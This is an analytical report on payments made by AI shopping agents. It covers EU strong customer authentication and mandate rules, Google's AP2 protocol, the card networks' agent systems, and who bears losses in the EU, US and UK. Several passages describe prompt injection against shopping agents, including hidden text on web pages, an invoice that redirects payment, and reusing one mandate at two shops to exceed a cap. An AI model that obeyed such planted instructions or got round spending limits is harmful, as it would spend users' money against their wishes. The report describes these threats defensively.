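An agent company might try to supply the missing mandate by having the agent accept checkout terms that authorise the shop to charge the user's card. The shop would then hold a mandate, at least on paper. But the PSR requires SCA when such a mandate is set up remotely with the payment service provider's involvement. Ashurst concludes that under the present rules, too, a mandate set up by an agent needs SCA unless an exception applies. If the provider takes no part in the set-up, the wording of the PSR's article does not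 require SCA, though the recital states without qualification that SCA should apply to the initial mandate. Even with a mandate, the purchase would still follow directly from an order made for the payer.

A more promising design is for the agent company to become the seller. It would buy the shoes with its own money and resell them to the user, who would have given it a mandate authenticated in advance. The user would then be giving permission to the payee, as the definition requires. The bedtime instruction would still count as a specific action triggering the charge, so the design works better for a standing arrangement to replace household supplies than for a request to buy shoes tonight. The company would also take on a seller's duties to consumers, including refunds for returned shoes.

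### Permission given to one seller

Berryman notes that a user can still give a standing mandate to the seller itself. For example, a user could authenticate when authorising an online grocer to charge a card for each delivery. The grocer could then charge €62 one week and €81 the next, because the definition, unlike the exemption for recurring payments, does not require equal amounts.

What an agent can do within this arrangement depends on what triggers the charge. Suppose the grocer delivers every Thursday and charges for whatever is in the basket. If an agent swaps oat milk for soya milk on Wednesday, the total changes, but the grocer would have charged the card anyway. A cautious bank might still treat the swap as "involvement" of the payer, and the text does not rule that out. If the grocer instead waits for the agent to press "order", each payment depends on an act done for the user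 and looks much more like an ordinary purchase.

With a direct debit, the seller collects money from the payer's bank account under a mandate, without fresh authentication. The PSR requires SCA when the payer sets up that mandate remotely and their own provider is directly involved.

The PSR would also create a new option for credit transfers, in which the payer's bank sends the money instead of the seller collecting it. Under Article 85a of the Council of the European Union's compromise text, the bank may make recurring transfers without fresh SCA if it meets four conditions:

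- The bank initiates each transfer after a request from the payee.
- The request rests on an agreement between payer and payee that sets out the frequency and amounts, including when the amounts can vary.
- The payer has agreed that the bank will carry out transfers in line with that agreement, and has authenticated this arrangement with SCA.
- The payer does not have to do anything further to start each transfer.

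This rule is meant to let bank transfers compete with cards, which sellers can already charge through merchant-initiated transactions. According to a recital, it should be possible to use the rule from the day the PSR enters into force, so banks could offer such transfers well before the main rules apply.

For the grocery order, the agreement could allow one transfer a week, with the amount depending on the basket. The bank would know the payee from the start and could refuse a second request in the same week. An agent could help the user choose the grocer, draw up the usual basket and notice when another shop becomes cheaper. Switching to that shop would require a new agreement and another authentication.

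This pattern does not suit a search across shops. To let the agent buy one pair of running shoes from any of 40 shops, the user would need a mandate with each shop and would have to authenticate up to 40 times. If the agent found another shop overnight, none of these mandates would cover it.

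## How payment networks record permission given in advance

When a user tells an agent it may buy from "any shop", neither the shop nor the bank has a record of that permission. Card networks and technology companies have settled on much the same solution. The user authenticates once, when setting the limits, and software turns those limits into a signed record. When the agent pays later, it sends this record or uses a payment token issued based on it. Other companies' computers can then check the payment against the limits.

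Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a useful example because its whole specification is public. It sets rules for messages between companies and doesn't move money itself. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, backed its launch in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Google released version 0.2 on 28 April 2026. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reported that this version added "Human Not Present" payments, in which nobody approves the purchase at the moment the agent makes it.

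### What the user signs

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the user's permission into two records. The checkout mandate covers the goods, and the agent shows it to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the card network, the seller's payment provider and the credential provider, which is a digital wallet or another firm that holds the user's card details. The user gives both mandates to the agent, which presents them to the other parties, whereas in EU payment law the payer gives a mandate to the seller and the bank.

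Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits, such as a maximum price. A closed mandate describes one finished order. The companies that check an order always receive closed mandates, but the signer varies.

If the user is present, the agent fills the basket and the seller's system signs the final order. The user then sees the shoes and the €95 total on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The user approves with a fingerprint or a similar check, and the trusted surface signs the closed mandates. This is close to a normal online checkout, which could often replace it, according to the specification.

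If the user is away, the process has more steps, which AP2's *Flow Examples* lists in roughly this order:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the trusted surface displays them.
2. The user authenticates and approves, and the trusted surface signs two open mandates. The user can now go to bed.
3. The agent fills a basket, and the seller's system signs the final order.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key.
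5. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and creates a payment token. It may first share the mandate with the card network and get a token from there.
6. The seller checks the order against both checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment provider checks the payment mandates that come with the token.
7. The seller and its payment provider return signed receipts.

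Two links connect these records. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching secret key. The closed mandates contain a hash of the seller's signed order (a short value that changes if anything in the order changes). If the seller raised the delivery charge from €6 to €16 after the agent had signed, the hashes would no longer match and the order would fail.

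The closed payment mandate specifies one amount and one payee, as dynamic linking requires. But the agent signs it, and the user has signed only a range, so AP2 does not by itself solve the problem with strong customer authentication.

### The running shoes, field by field

The documentation of AP2 uses a similar purchase as an example, an instruction to buy certain shoes when the price falls below $100. "Any running shoes from any shop for up to €100" is harder to write down. These are the main limits that the user could sign before bed:

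| Limit | What the mandates could contain | The €95 order at 3 a.m. | What would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total price | At most 10,000 cents, in euros | Passes | A total of €105, or a price in another currency |
| Product | One item from a list of product identifiers | Passes if the pair is on the list | A pair that is not on the list, or socks added to the basket |
| Seller | A list of shops, or no limit | Passes if the shop is on the list or there is no list | A shop missing from the list |
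| Expiry | 7 a.m. | Passes | The same order at 7.05 a.m. |
| Card | One particular card | Passes | A payment from another card |

The price limit works best. It applies to the amount the seller will receive, so a charge of €105 fails a €100 limit without any argument over whether the limit was meant to include delivery. Software still has to write the number correctly. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation gives it as 100.50. An agent that wrote "100" to mean €100 would be limited to €1.

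A mandate's expiry is just as easy to check. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task. The sample mandate in the documentation lasts exactly one hour, but an overnight search would need about eight hours.

AP2's standard product limit has no field for "running shoes", the product in the bedtime instruction. The limit is a list of acceptable items, each with an identifier and a title, and an item passes only if its identifier is on the list. The agent could turn the phrase into a list before the user signs, such as three models in the user's size. But the identifier will often be a stock number, and shops commonly use their own numbering. Three models at four shops might therefore need twelve entries, and such a list cannot cover "any shop".

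The agent could instead leave out the product limit, since AP2 doesn't require one. The seller would then have nothing to compare the goods with, and a €95 toaster would pass every check that the shoes pass. AP2 lets a seller require the user to come back and confirm if the seller is unsure whether it can meet the request, for instance because the request is not for a specific product.

AP2 treats an order that clearly breaches the limits differently from one that may or may not fit them. A €105 order gets a final refusal, after which the agent can presumably try another pair of shoes. If the seller or the credential provider cannot tell whether an order fits, it returns an "unresolved constraint" error, and the agent can ask the user to approve the finished order directly. The same happens if a mandate contains a type of limit that the seller's software doesn't recognise, because AP2 requires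 every unknown limit to count as failed. At 3 a.m., either result delays the purchase until morning unless the agent finds another pair that passes.

An overnight purchase is therefore most likely to go through if the user has picked a few models and shops in advance. Choosing them restores some of the pause for thought that the user lost by delegating, but it also means the user has done a good part of the shopping.

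### What the other companies can see

The seller sees only the relevant entries in the limits on goods and shops. If the user allowed four shops, the shop that gets the order can check that its own name is listed without learning the other three. The €100 ceiling is in the payment mandate, which is not addressed to the seller. This helps the buyer, because a shop that knew the ceiling would have a reason to raise its price to that amount. But AP2 allows one company to fill several roles, so a large marketplace that processes its own payments could end up with both mandates.

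AP2 requires the credential provider, the network "if applicable", and the seller's payment provider to check the payment mandate, but not the issuer. The issuer may receive the mandate and a signal that an agent took part, but if it gets only the usual card message, it will see €95 and the name of a shop, as before. The issuer can still challenge the payment through 3-D Secure, even if the mandate is valid.

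How far others can rely on the user's signature depends on whose key made it. In one of the two arrangements AP2 allows, an outside body such as a bank issues the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign. AP2's example uses a Digital Payment Credential, a format for which EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework in June. The user can then give mandates to many agents, and a seller needs to trust only the credential's issuer.

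In the other arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after its app gets the user's approval. The company must prevent the agent from accessing that key. This is simpler to set up, but the seller receives only the company's statement that the user agreed. If the user later denies agreeing, that evidence comes from the company whose own product is in question.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

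AP2 specifies the form of the permission but not the payment method. The card networks and Stripe, a payments company, started with the payment token. Their systems can be compared by who issues the token and what restricts it.

Visa launched Visa Intelligent Commerce in April 2025. Visa issues a token for use by a particular agent, and the user confirms with a passkey when adding the card and setting an instruction. The agent company sends Visa a structured version of that instruction, with details such as the amount. Visa has to see the instruction because it releases the payment details when the agent's request matches it.

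Mastercard Agent Pay, launched the same week, also relies on tokens from the network and can use passkeys. According to Birch, Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. Mastercard has also added a record called Verifiable Intent, which is meant to connect the consumer's authorisation, the instructions to the agent and the eventual purchase, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026). Mastercard developed it with Google. As in AP2, each company receives the part of the record it needs, so the proof can accompany the payment instead of being held only by the network.

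OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol on 29 September 2025. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* says it connects an AI model directly to a seller's checkout and takes payment through a "SharedPaymentToken". At launch, Stripe issued each token for one seller, with a maximum amount and a time limit. The buyer confirmed each order inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Because a person was present and had just seen the basket, the protocol did not need a signed record of instructions given in advance.

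| System | Who issues the payment token | What restricts it | The person's check | Who receives the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Credential provider, sometimes through the network | One order that fits the signed limits | Approval on a trusted surface | Sellers and payment firms each see the relevant limits |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa | The agent and the user's instruction | Passkey | The agent company and Visa |
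| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard | A registered agent, and the user's recorded intent where Verifiable Intent is in use | Passkey | The agent company, with parts shared as needed |
| OpenAI and Stripe, as launched | Stripe | One seller, an amount and a period | Confirmation in ChatGPT | OpenAI; the seller receives the order |

In all four, the seller and the issuer receive fields that software has extracted from the conversation, and neither needs the conversation itself. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that whoever runs the agent usually holds the only full record of what the user asked for.

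The launch version of the OpenAI and Stripe protocol would have required the user to stay up and tap a button to buy the shoes. The card networks' systems could in principle allow the overnight purchase, if the agent company offered it and the issuer approved the payment without a challenge. The systems also overlap more than the table shows, because Mastercard backs AP2 as well as running Agent Pay, and AP2 allows a credential provider to get its token from a card network.

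### Work on a common record

A shop that wants to sell to every agent may have to support several of these systems. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants in October against waiting for one protocol to become the standard, because probably none will. AP2 is optional even within Google's own standards. It is an extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the wider shopping process, and according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, it is active only if both the seller and the agent's platform support it.

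The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys, is trying to narrow the differences. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026 that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent. One working group deals with how users delegate actions to agents, including how to distinguish what the user started from what the agent started. At launch its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, according to the FIDO Alliance. A second group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases that agents initiate. The membership is encouraging, since rivals who write a standard together have some reason to adopt it. Google argued in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the move would keep AP2 independent of any one platform.

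On 1 September 2026, EMVCo (2026) released a draft framework for card payments by agents and took comments until 30 September. The draft concentrates on permissions that last: repeat purchases, budgets shared by several payments, and what happens after a sale.

A signature is poorly suited to enforcing a limit on total spending because it records a single moment. Suppose a user gives an agent €300 a month for household shopping, and a grocer charges €180 and a pharmacy €150. Each payment is under €300 and each shop could check the same valid signature, but the total is €330, so somebody has to keep a running total. AP2 has a budget limit and states that checking it requires tracking earlier payments, which a single credential provider could do. Tracking is harder if the agent uses cards from two wallets.

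EMVCo proposes Intent Services, a shared layer where payment companies could register, look up and update the user's permission before, during and after a payment. EMVCo presents this as a complement to signed records like Verifiable Intent. Companies could also use it to record that the user has changed their mind. The drawback is that one more service would hold information about what people plan to buy, and the companies involved would need to agree on who may see it.

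Even ordinary instructions would be difficult for such a service to handle. In an example from Subscription Insider, a customer tells an agent to reorder dog food when it runs low but spend no more than $80 a month. AP2 lets a user allow one payment a month of up to $80, but this would block a second $35 order in the same month, even though the two orders total only $70. It also lets a user allow payments on demand up to a total of $80, but that total doesn't reset, so the user would have to sign again every month. Payment companies also can't check whether the dog food is running low.

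Subscription Insider notes that the draft creates no new requirements for merchants. EMVCo describes the draft as a basis for possible specifications and says it may later add a standard way to mark a card payment as made by an agent and to identify that agent. In September, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International began separate joint work on a common way to identify agents, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026).

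### What is running, and where

Agent payments in Europe have moved beyond demonstrations, but it is unclear how far. According to Birch, the live purchases Visa announced in July involved companies such as the travel site lastminute.com and the retailer Frasers. He also reports that Mastercard says all its European issuers are now enabled for Agent Pay. Danske Bank and Mastercard have completed what they describe as Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent.

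Visa's claim describes a live service with a limited group of participants. Mastercard's is about capability, and a bank can be ready to accept agent payments without its customers making any. The Danish payment was a first transaction, which shows little more than that the technology works. None of the three claims gives the number or value of agent payments, so they cannot show what share of European shopping is done by agents.

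The OpenAI and Stripe service opened in the United States in September 2025, letting people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. Visa had connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT by June 2026, according to *Agent Payments Protocol* on the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, a site with no named author. Meta's figures for its Muse agent point to real demand, but they come from an agent company, not a card network, and they give an average purchase price without the number of purchases needed to calculate a total.

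The term "agent payment" also covers purchases where the user is present, such as when an agent fills a basket and waits for the user to tap to approve. AP2's documentation places fully delegated purchases in "the near future", and its sample programs use simulated payment providers. The user-absent mode is the part of AP2 that matters most to the sleeping shoe buyer, but it has the least public evidence of use.

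Consumers seem particularly cautious about letting an agent authorise payments. In a survey cited in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 37% said they would allow this, while 56% would let an agent search for and compare products.

### What a signature on limits can prove

Signed limits are useful even if agents are unreliable, because they cap the damage an agent can do. AP2 assumes that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If a dishonest web page takes over an agent, the agent still can't spend €500 under a €100 mandate, provided that the companies further along the payment chain check the limit. This is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise hand over a card number.

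An agent could get around the cap by presenting the same open mandate to two shops at once and placing two €95 orders, for €190 in all. AP2 forbids this and calls for agent companies to have ordinary code, not the language model, control the signing key. Credential providers and networks may refuse overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they don't, the single-purchase limit depends on software run by the same company whose agent is suspected of breaking it.

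The agent can still make a bad purchase within the limits. Security researchers have shown that planted instructions can steer shopping agents towards particular products. AP2 acknowledges this risk and relies on the limits to cap the loss.

A more basic difficulty is that the agent drafts the limits. Suppose the user runs on roads and the agent lists three trail shoes. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of the request, and the user sees the product names before approving. Careful reading would catch the mistake, but a tired user might approve the list. Every later check would then succeed, because the shoe is on the list, the price is under €100 and the signatures are valid. AP2's documentation suggests that a card network could settle a dispute by comparing the purchase with the mandate the user signed. Here that comparison would favour the seller, although the user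 never wanted trail shoes.

The AP2 documentation calls its principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but "Verifiable Intent" is an overstatement. Other companies can verify only that a person, or an agent company on that person's behalf, accepted certain limits at a certain time. This is good evidence of consent to those limits, but only indirect evidence of what the person intended.

Some wishes cannot be turned into limits. Another of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can check the number of tickets and the price, but to check "close to the main stage" it would need a list of seats or blocks, which the agent may not have for a new venue. A language model could judge whether a seat is close enough, but AP2 requires all checks to run in predictable code because a model can be fooled. So the user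 must either spell out the wish or trust the agent with it. AP2 lets developers add new types of limit, which will help with details like shoe width, but each new type needs an exact rule for checking it, and every company that checks the order has to support it.

The user might also decide at midnight not to buy the shoes. AP2 recommends that agent companies let users manage active mandates, but it doesn't cover controls outside the agent company's own software. If the app is down or the agent ignores the change, the signed limits could still look valid to a shop until 7 a.m. This is a practical reason for short expiry times and for the kind of shared record that EMVCo has proposed.

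## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

Signed limits can reduce the loss when an agent pays wrongly, but someone still has to bear the rest. Under payment law, who bears it depends mostly on whether the payer authorised the payment. The payer's bank usually has to refund an unauthorised payment, but a payer who authorised the payment usually has to pursue the recipient or hope that the card network's dispute process reverses it.

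### How one word came to decide so much

Lawmakers had two typical situations in mind, one where a thief uses a stolen card and one where a cardholder enters a PIN and later regrets the purchase. It makes sense for the bank to refund the theft, since banks run the security systems and can spread the cost over all their customers, and for the cardholder to pay for the regretted purchase. In both situations the person who made the payment also wanted it, so knowing who made it was a good way to tell who had consented.

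An agent's mistake fits neither situation, because the user chose the agent, connected the card and asked for shoes, but didn't choose the payment.

A payment is also still authorised if the buyer is unhappy with the purchase. Someone who agreed to pay a shop €95 for shoes has authorised the payment even if the shoes fall apart in a week, and their complaint is against the shop.

### What the EU requires of banks

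PSD2 lets a payer consent in advance, in a form agreed with the bank, so the user can consent before going to sleep. But the user set the €100 limit in a conversation with the agent, not in a form agreed with the bank. If the agent spends €140, the bank can argue that using the payment token was the agreed form of consent, and the user can argue that they agreed to spend only €100. PSD2 doesn't settle which of them is right.

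The PSR would add that a payment is unauthorised if a third party acting without the user's consent "initiated or modified" it. Member states disagreed about this sentence during drafting. In their comments in the Council of the EU's *Consolidation PSR Art. 49-84 of the Questionnaire Ddl 02/05/25* (2025), Portugal and Greece wanted to limit it to payments made with fraudulently obtained credentials, while Slovenia preferred to cover any third party acting without consent. The April 2026 compromise text uses the broader wording and gives stolen credentials as an example. The broader wording is better for people who use agents, because a criminal who manipulates an agent may not need to steal a password.

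If a customer denies authorising a payment, PSD2 requires the bank to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly and that no technical fault affected it. The bank's record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent. Under the Council of the European Union's compromise text, the bank would have to prove that the payment was *authorised*, and even strong customer authentication (SCA) would not necessarily be enough. Before deciding against the customer, the bank would also have to invite them to explain what happened, and they could cite the bedtime instruction.

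The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. PSD2 allows an exception if the bank reasonably suspects fraud and reports this to the national authority. The PSR would also let a bank hold back the refund if it had good reason to suspect gross negligence. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or justify its refusal. Customers would have up to 18 months to report a payment, instead of 13.

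After a theft, the payer can lose up to €50, but loses nothing if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment. They bear the whole loss if they acted fraudulently, or if they deliberately or through gross negligence broke their duty to protect their credentials. PSD2's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN beside the card where others can easily recognise it. A user who pastes a banking password into an agent's settings risks being accused of similar carelessness, while one who connects the card through the bank's own process and gets a token for the agent has a much better defence.

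If the bank did not require SCA, the payer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently, even if they were grossly negligent. The PSR would state that this also applies when a provider uses an exemption, and if the seller's provider chose the exemption, that provider would have to reimburse the payer's bank for its loss. This would protect payers for many of the payments that agents make overnight. If Berryman is right that an agent's purchase is not a merchant-initiated transaction, an issuer that accepts it as one skips a required check and bears the loss if the payment proves unauthorised.

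### Refunds for authorised payments in the EU

Under EU law, payers can also get refunds for some payments they did authorise. One rule covers payments initiated by or through the payee, which include card payments. The payer can get a full refund if the authorisation didn't specify an exact sum and the charge exceeded what they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to request it. Lawmakers were thinking of hotels and car hire, but the rule could also help a user whose agent overspends.

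The PSR would add a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster pretending to be their bank. It would also protect payers from losses if a bank had good reason to suspect fraud but failed to suspend the payment.

Another new refund rule would require the payer's bank to refund a payment unless it gave the payer evidence that both its own systems and those of the payee's provider had monitored the payment for fraud. Without that evidence, only fraud by the payer would defeat the claim. Berryman (2026), in *The monitoring you have to prove*, points out that the rule doesn't depend on authorisation, and that the text leaves open how the payer's bank would obtain evidence from the payee's side. If courts read the rule literally, it could become the easiest way to recover money that an agent sent to a fraudster, since nobody would have to work out what the user had consented to.

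### Debit and credit cards in the United States

In the US, a federal rule called Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumer accounts. The rule, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the "access device" to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

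The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on these terms, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, lists debit cards, PINs and other means of initiating a transfer as access devices. That category could well include a payment token. Under the commentary, if a consumer gives a card to a relative or colleague who then spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable for the excess until they notify the bank.

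That exception refers to a person, and software is not a person, but this may not help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user initiated the transfer. If the company behind the agent is the person, the user gave that company access.

A consumer who is tricked into giving a criminal access is better protected. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, a transfer by someone who got access through fraud or robbery is unauthorised. Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a law firm, found that this interpretation rejects the argument that the consumer had still "furnished" the device.

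A US consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who leaves an unauthorised transfer on a statement unreported for more than 60 days can lose the full amount of transfers made after those 60 days. A bank can hold the consumer liable only if it has made certain disclosures, according to the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*. Carelessness does not raise these limits, so a US consumer who wrote a PIN on the card is better protected than an EU consumer who did the same.

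Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase counts as authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder made it look as if the user had permission. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held Martin responsible because he had handed over the card voluntarily. A court could easily treat an agent with a valid token the same way.

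Regulation Z makes up for this by letting a credit card user dispute a charge for goods that the seller failed to deliver as agreed, and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. Debit card users don't have this right in the same form.

### Card-network disputes

Card networks have their own dispute rules, which apply in addition to the law. These let an issuer reverse a payment (a chargeback) on set grounds such as fraud, non-delivery, goods that don't match their description, or an incorrect amount. A misunderstanding between a buyer and the buyer's own software fits none of the traditional grounds. If the agent accepts a price of €140 and the shop charges €140, the amount is correct as far as the shop is concerned. The buyer would have to call the payment fraud, and the shop would reply that it received a valid token.

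The issuer generally bears the loss from card fraud if it authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure, and the seller's side generally bears it otherwise. Agents complicate this because the user may have authenticated only once, when connecting the card. If a card network counts that check as covering later purchases, fraud losses move from sellers to issuers. This gives sellers a reason to accept purchases made by agents and issuers a reason to decline them.

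Panellists at the November 2026 annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large US banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Signed records like those in AP2 would help only if they reached the person deciding the dispute.

### The UK's refunds for people tricked into paying

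The UK goes further than the EU or the US in refunding authorised payments. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. Splitting the cost gives the receiving bank a reason to keep fraudsters from opening accounts. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rules do not cover card payments.

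It is unclear whether this protects someone whose agent falls for the trick. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary that the UK think tank published on 2 December 2026, gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment.

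The owner could claim that the payment was unauthorised. UK law allows consent in advance, so the bank can answer that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices. The owner could then claim under the APP scheme, which covers businesses this small. But the scheme requires a fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster deceived software. RUSI concludes that such payments may be too "authorised" for the first claim and "not sufficiently human-led" for the second.

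The owner's position may be somewhat better than this suggests. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and freedom to choose recipients. If the owner gave only the narrower authority, they have a good argument that they never consented to a payment to new details. On the second claim, fraudsters have always deceived companies by deceiving someone who works for them, and a court could treat an agent similarly. But banks can't be expected to pay readily because of an analogy, and customers need to know who would bear the loss before they delegate. The Financial Conduct Authority published guidance on agents in November (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*), but its framework for them is still to come.

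### Four ways the shoe purchase can go wrong

The user has again asked for running shoes for up to €100 and gone to bed. The table shows who would probably bear the loss:

| What goes wrong | EU | US debit card | US credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €140 | Unclear | User | Probably the user |
| The agent buys the wrong size for €95 | User, who can return the shoes | User, unless the shop accepts returns | User, unless the shop accepts returns |
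| A fake shop deceives the agent | User, unless a card dispute succeeds | User, unless a card dispute succeeds | Seller's side or issuer |
| A criminal takes over the agent | Bank, unless the user was grossly negligent | Probably the bank, apart from the user's share | Issuer, apart from at most $50 |

**The agent pays €140.** In the EU, who bears the loss depends largely on whether the limit is also a spending limit at the bank. If it is, the PSR would forbid the bank to execute the payment, and a bank that executed it anyway would struggle to prove authorisation. If only the agent had the limit, the bank can rely on the agreed form of consent, but it still has to persuade a court that the user consented to €140.

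If the bank wins that argument, the user can try to claim the refund for unexpectedly large card payments. They would argue that the bedtime instruction was the authorisation and didn't specify an exact amount, and that nobody who sets a €100 limit expects to pay €140. The bank would answer that the authorisation came when the agent submitted an order for exactly €140. A refund would cover the full €140, not just the excess €40, so the user would still have to settle with the shop or return the shoes.

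US law is harsher on the user here. The debit card user gave the agent access and is liable if it overspends, at least until they tell the bank to stop its payments. The transfer also does not count as unauthorised, because the user benefited from it by receiving the shoes. The same rule about benefit applies to the credit card user, who also faces the ruling in *Martin*.

**The agent buys the wrong size.** The payment is within the limit and the user authorised purchases of this kind, so the bank owes nothing in the EU or the US. An EU consumer who uses the fourteen-day right to withdraw gets back the price and the standard delivery charge, but generally pays to return the shoes. US federal law has no general right to return online purchases, so the user depends on the shop's policy. A credit card dispute would probably fail, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. The user might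 have a claim against the agent company, but few people would go to court over €95.

**A fake shop deceives the agent.** Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, went into administration in January 2026, and fraudsters set up copies of its website. According to RUSI, a scam-checking service found in June that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in answers to shopping queries. An agent told to buy from "any shop" could pay €95 to one of these fake sites and receive nothing.

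The user allowed any shop, so the payment is probably authorised. The PSR's refund for impersonation would not help, because the fraudster impersonated a shop, not the user's bank. The user's best hope is a chargeback for non-delivery or, once the PSR applies, a refund if the banks cannot show they monitored the payment. In the US, a credit card user has a legal right to dispute the charge, while a debit card user relies mainly on the network's rules. Any further charges the criminals make with the card details they collected are unauthorised and much easier to recover, and a single-use token would prevent them.

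**A criminal takes over the agent.** If the criminal uses the agent to send money to their own account, the user has not consented and the EU bank has to refund the payment. If the criminal took over through hidden instructions on a web page, the user probably could not have noticed, so even the €50 share should not apply. In the US, the transfer also seems unauthorized, because the criminal had no authority and the user received no benefit. A bank might still argue that the agent made the transfer and that the user had given it access. That argument seems weak when a criminal controlled the agent, but the commentary on Regulation E discusses criminals who get access from the consumer, not from the consumer's software.

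The hardest disputes will be over whether a criminal deceived an agent or took it over. A fake shop may state that its shoes are genuine, or hide an instruction for the agent to ignore other shops. Both reach the AI model as text on a page, and both influence what it does next. Yet under EU law the user might lose the money in one case and get it back in the other. The PSR's word "modified" will help when hidden text replaces the recipient of a payment that the agent had already decided to make, but much less when the text persuades the agent to choose the wrong shop.

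### What agent providers' terms say

When the bank owes nothing, the user's obvious next claim is against the company that provides the agent. The Future of Privacy Forum says these companies manage their risk partly through contract terms that disclaim responsibility for transactions between the user and a shop. If a user who agreed to such terms received the wrong shoes, the company would tell them to contact the seller.

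These disclaimers may not always be enforceable. US courts can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that terms placing all responsibility on the user may be challenged on this ground. It adds that a company cannot use its terms to remove the user's statutory right to undo certain electronic mistakes. In the EU, unfair standard terms do not bind consumers. Even without the disclaimer, the user must still show that the company broke a duty, and the evidence is usually in the company's logs. The EU's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they compensate for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money spent on a mistaken purchase.

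### Who should pay

One proposal is to treat everything an agent does as the user's own act. The main advantage is certainty, because shops and banks could accept an agent's payment without investigating the user's private conversation with it. Users would also have a reason to choose agents carefully and set low limits. US law already does much the same with people who lend out their cards. But a person who lends a card to a colleague knows something about the colleague, whereas a user can't inspect an AI model or see the web pages that influence it. The rule would put losses on the party least able to prevent them. If it extended to hijacked agents, it would also take away protection that victims of card theft have had for decades.

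Another proposal would make any payment beyond the recorded limits unauthorised. Banks could then check each payment by computer before the money leaves, and the €140 case would be resolved in the user's favour. The rule would also give banks and networks an incentive to check limits properly. The most serious objection is that it protects users only as well as the limits describe what they want. The payments for the wrong size and to the fake shop would both pass the check. Agent companies draft the limits, so they could avoid disputes by proposing broad ones, such as "any goods up to €500", that tired users would approve. Banks would have to refund overspending caused by companies they did not choose, sometimes to customers who kept the goods.

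The remaining proposal is to place losses on agent providers. According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York said at the November conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers design the agent, can fix a recurring fault for every user at once, and can build the cost of mistakes into their prices. They also hold the best record of what the user asked for.

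EU law already has a model for allocating this loss. When a licensed payment initiation firm is liable for an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, and the firm must then compensate the bank immediately. The firm also has to prove that nothing went wrong on its side. If the same rule applied to agent companies, users would not have to sue anyone, and a record of the agent's limits could show when the company must compensate the bank. Extending the rule this way seems the most workable of the proposals for dealing with overspending and hijacked agents.

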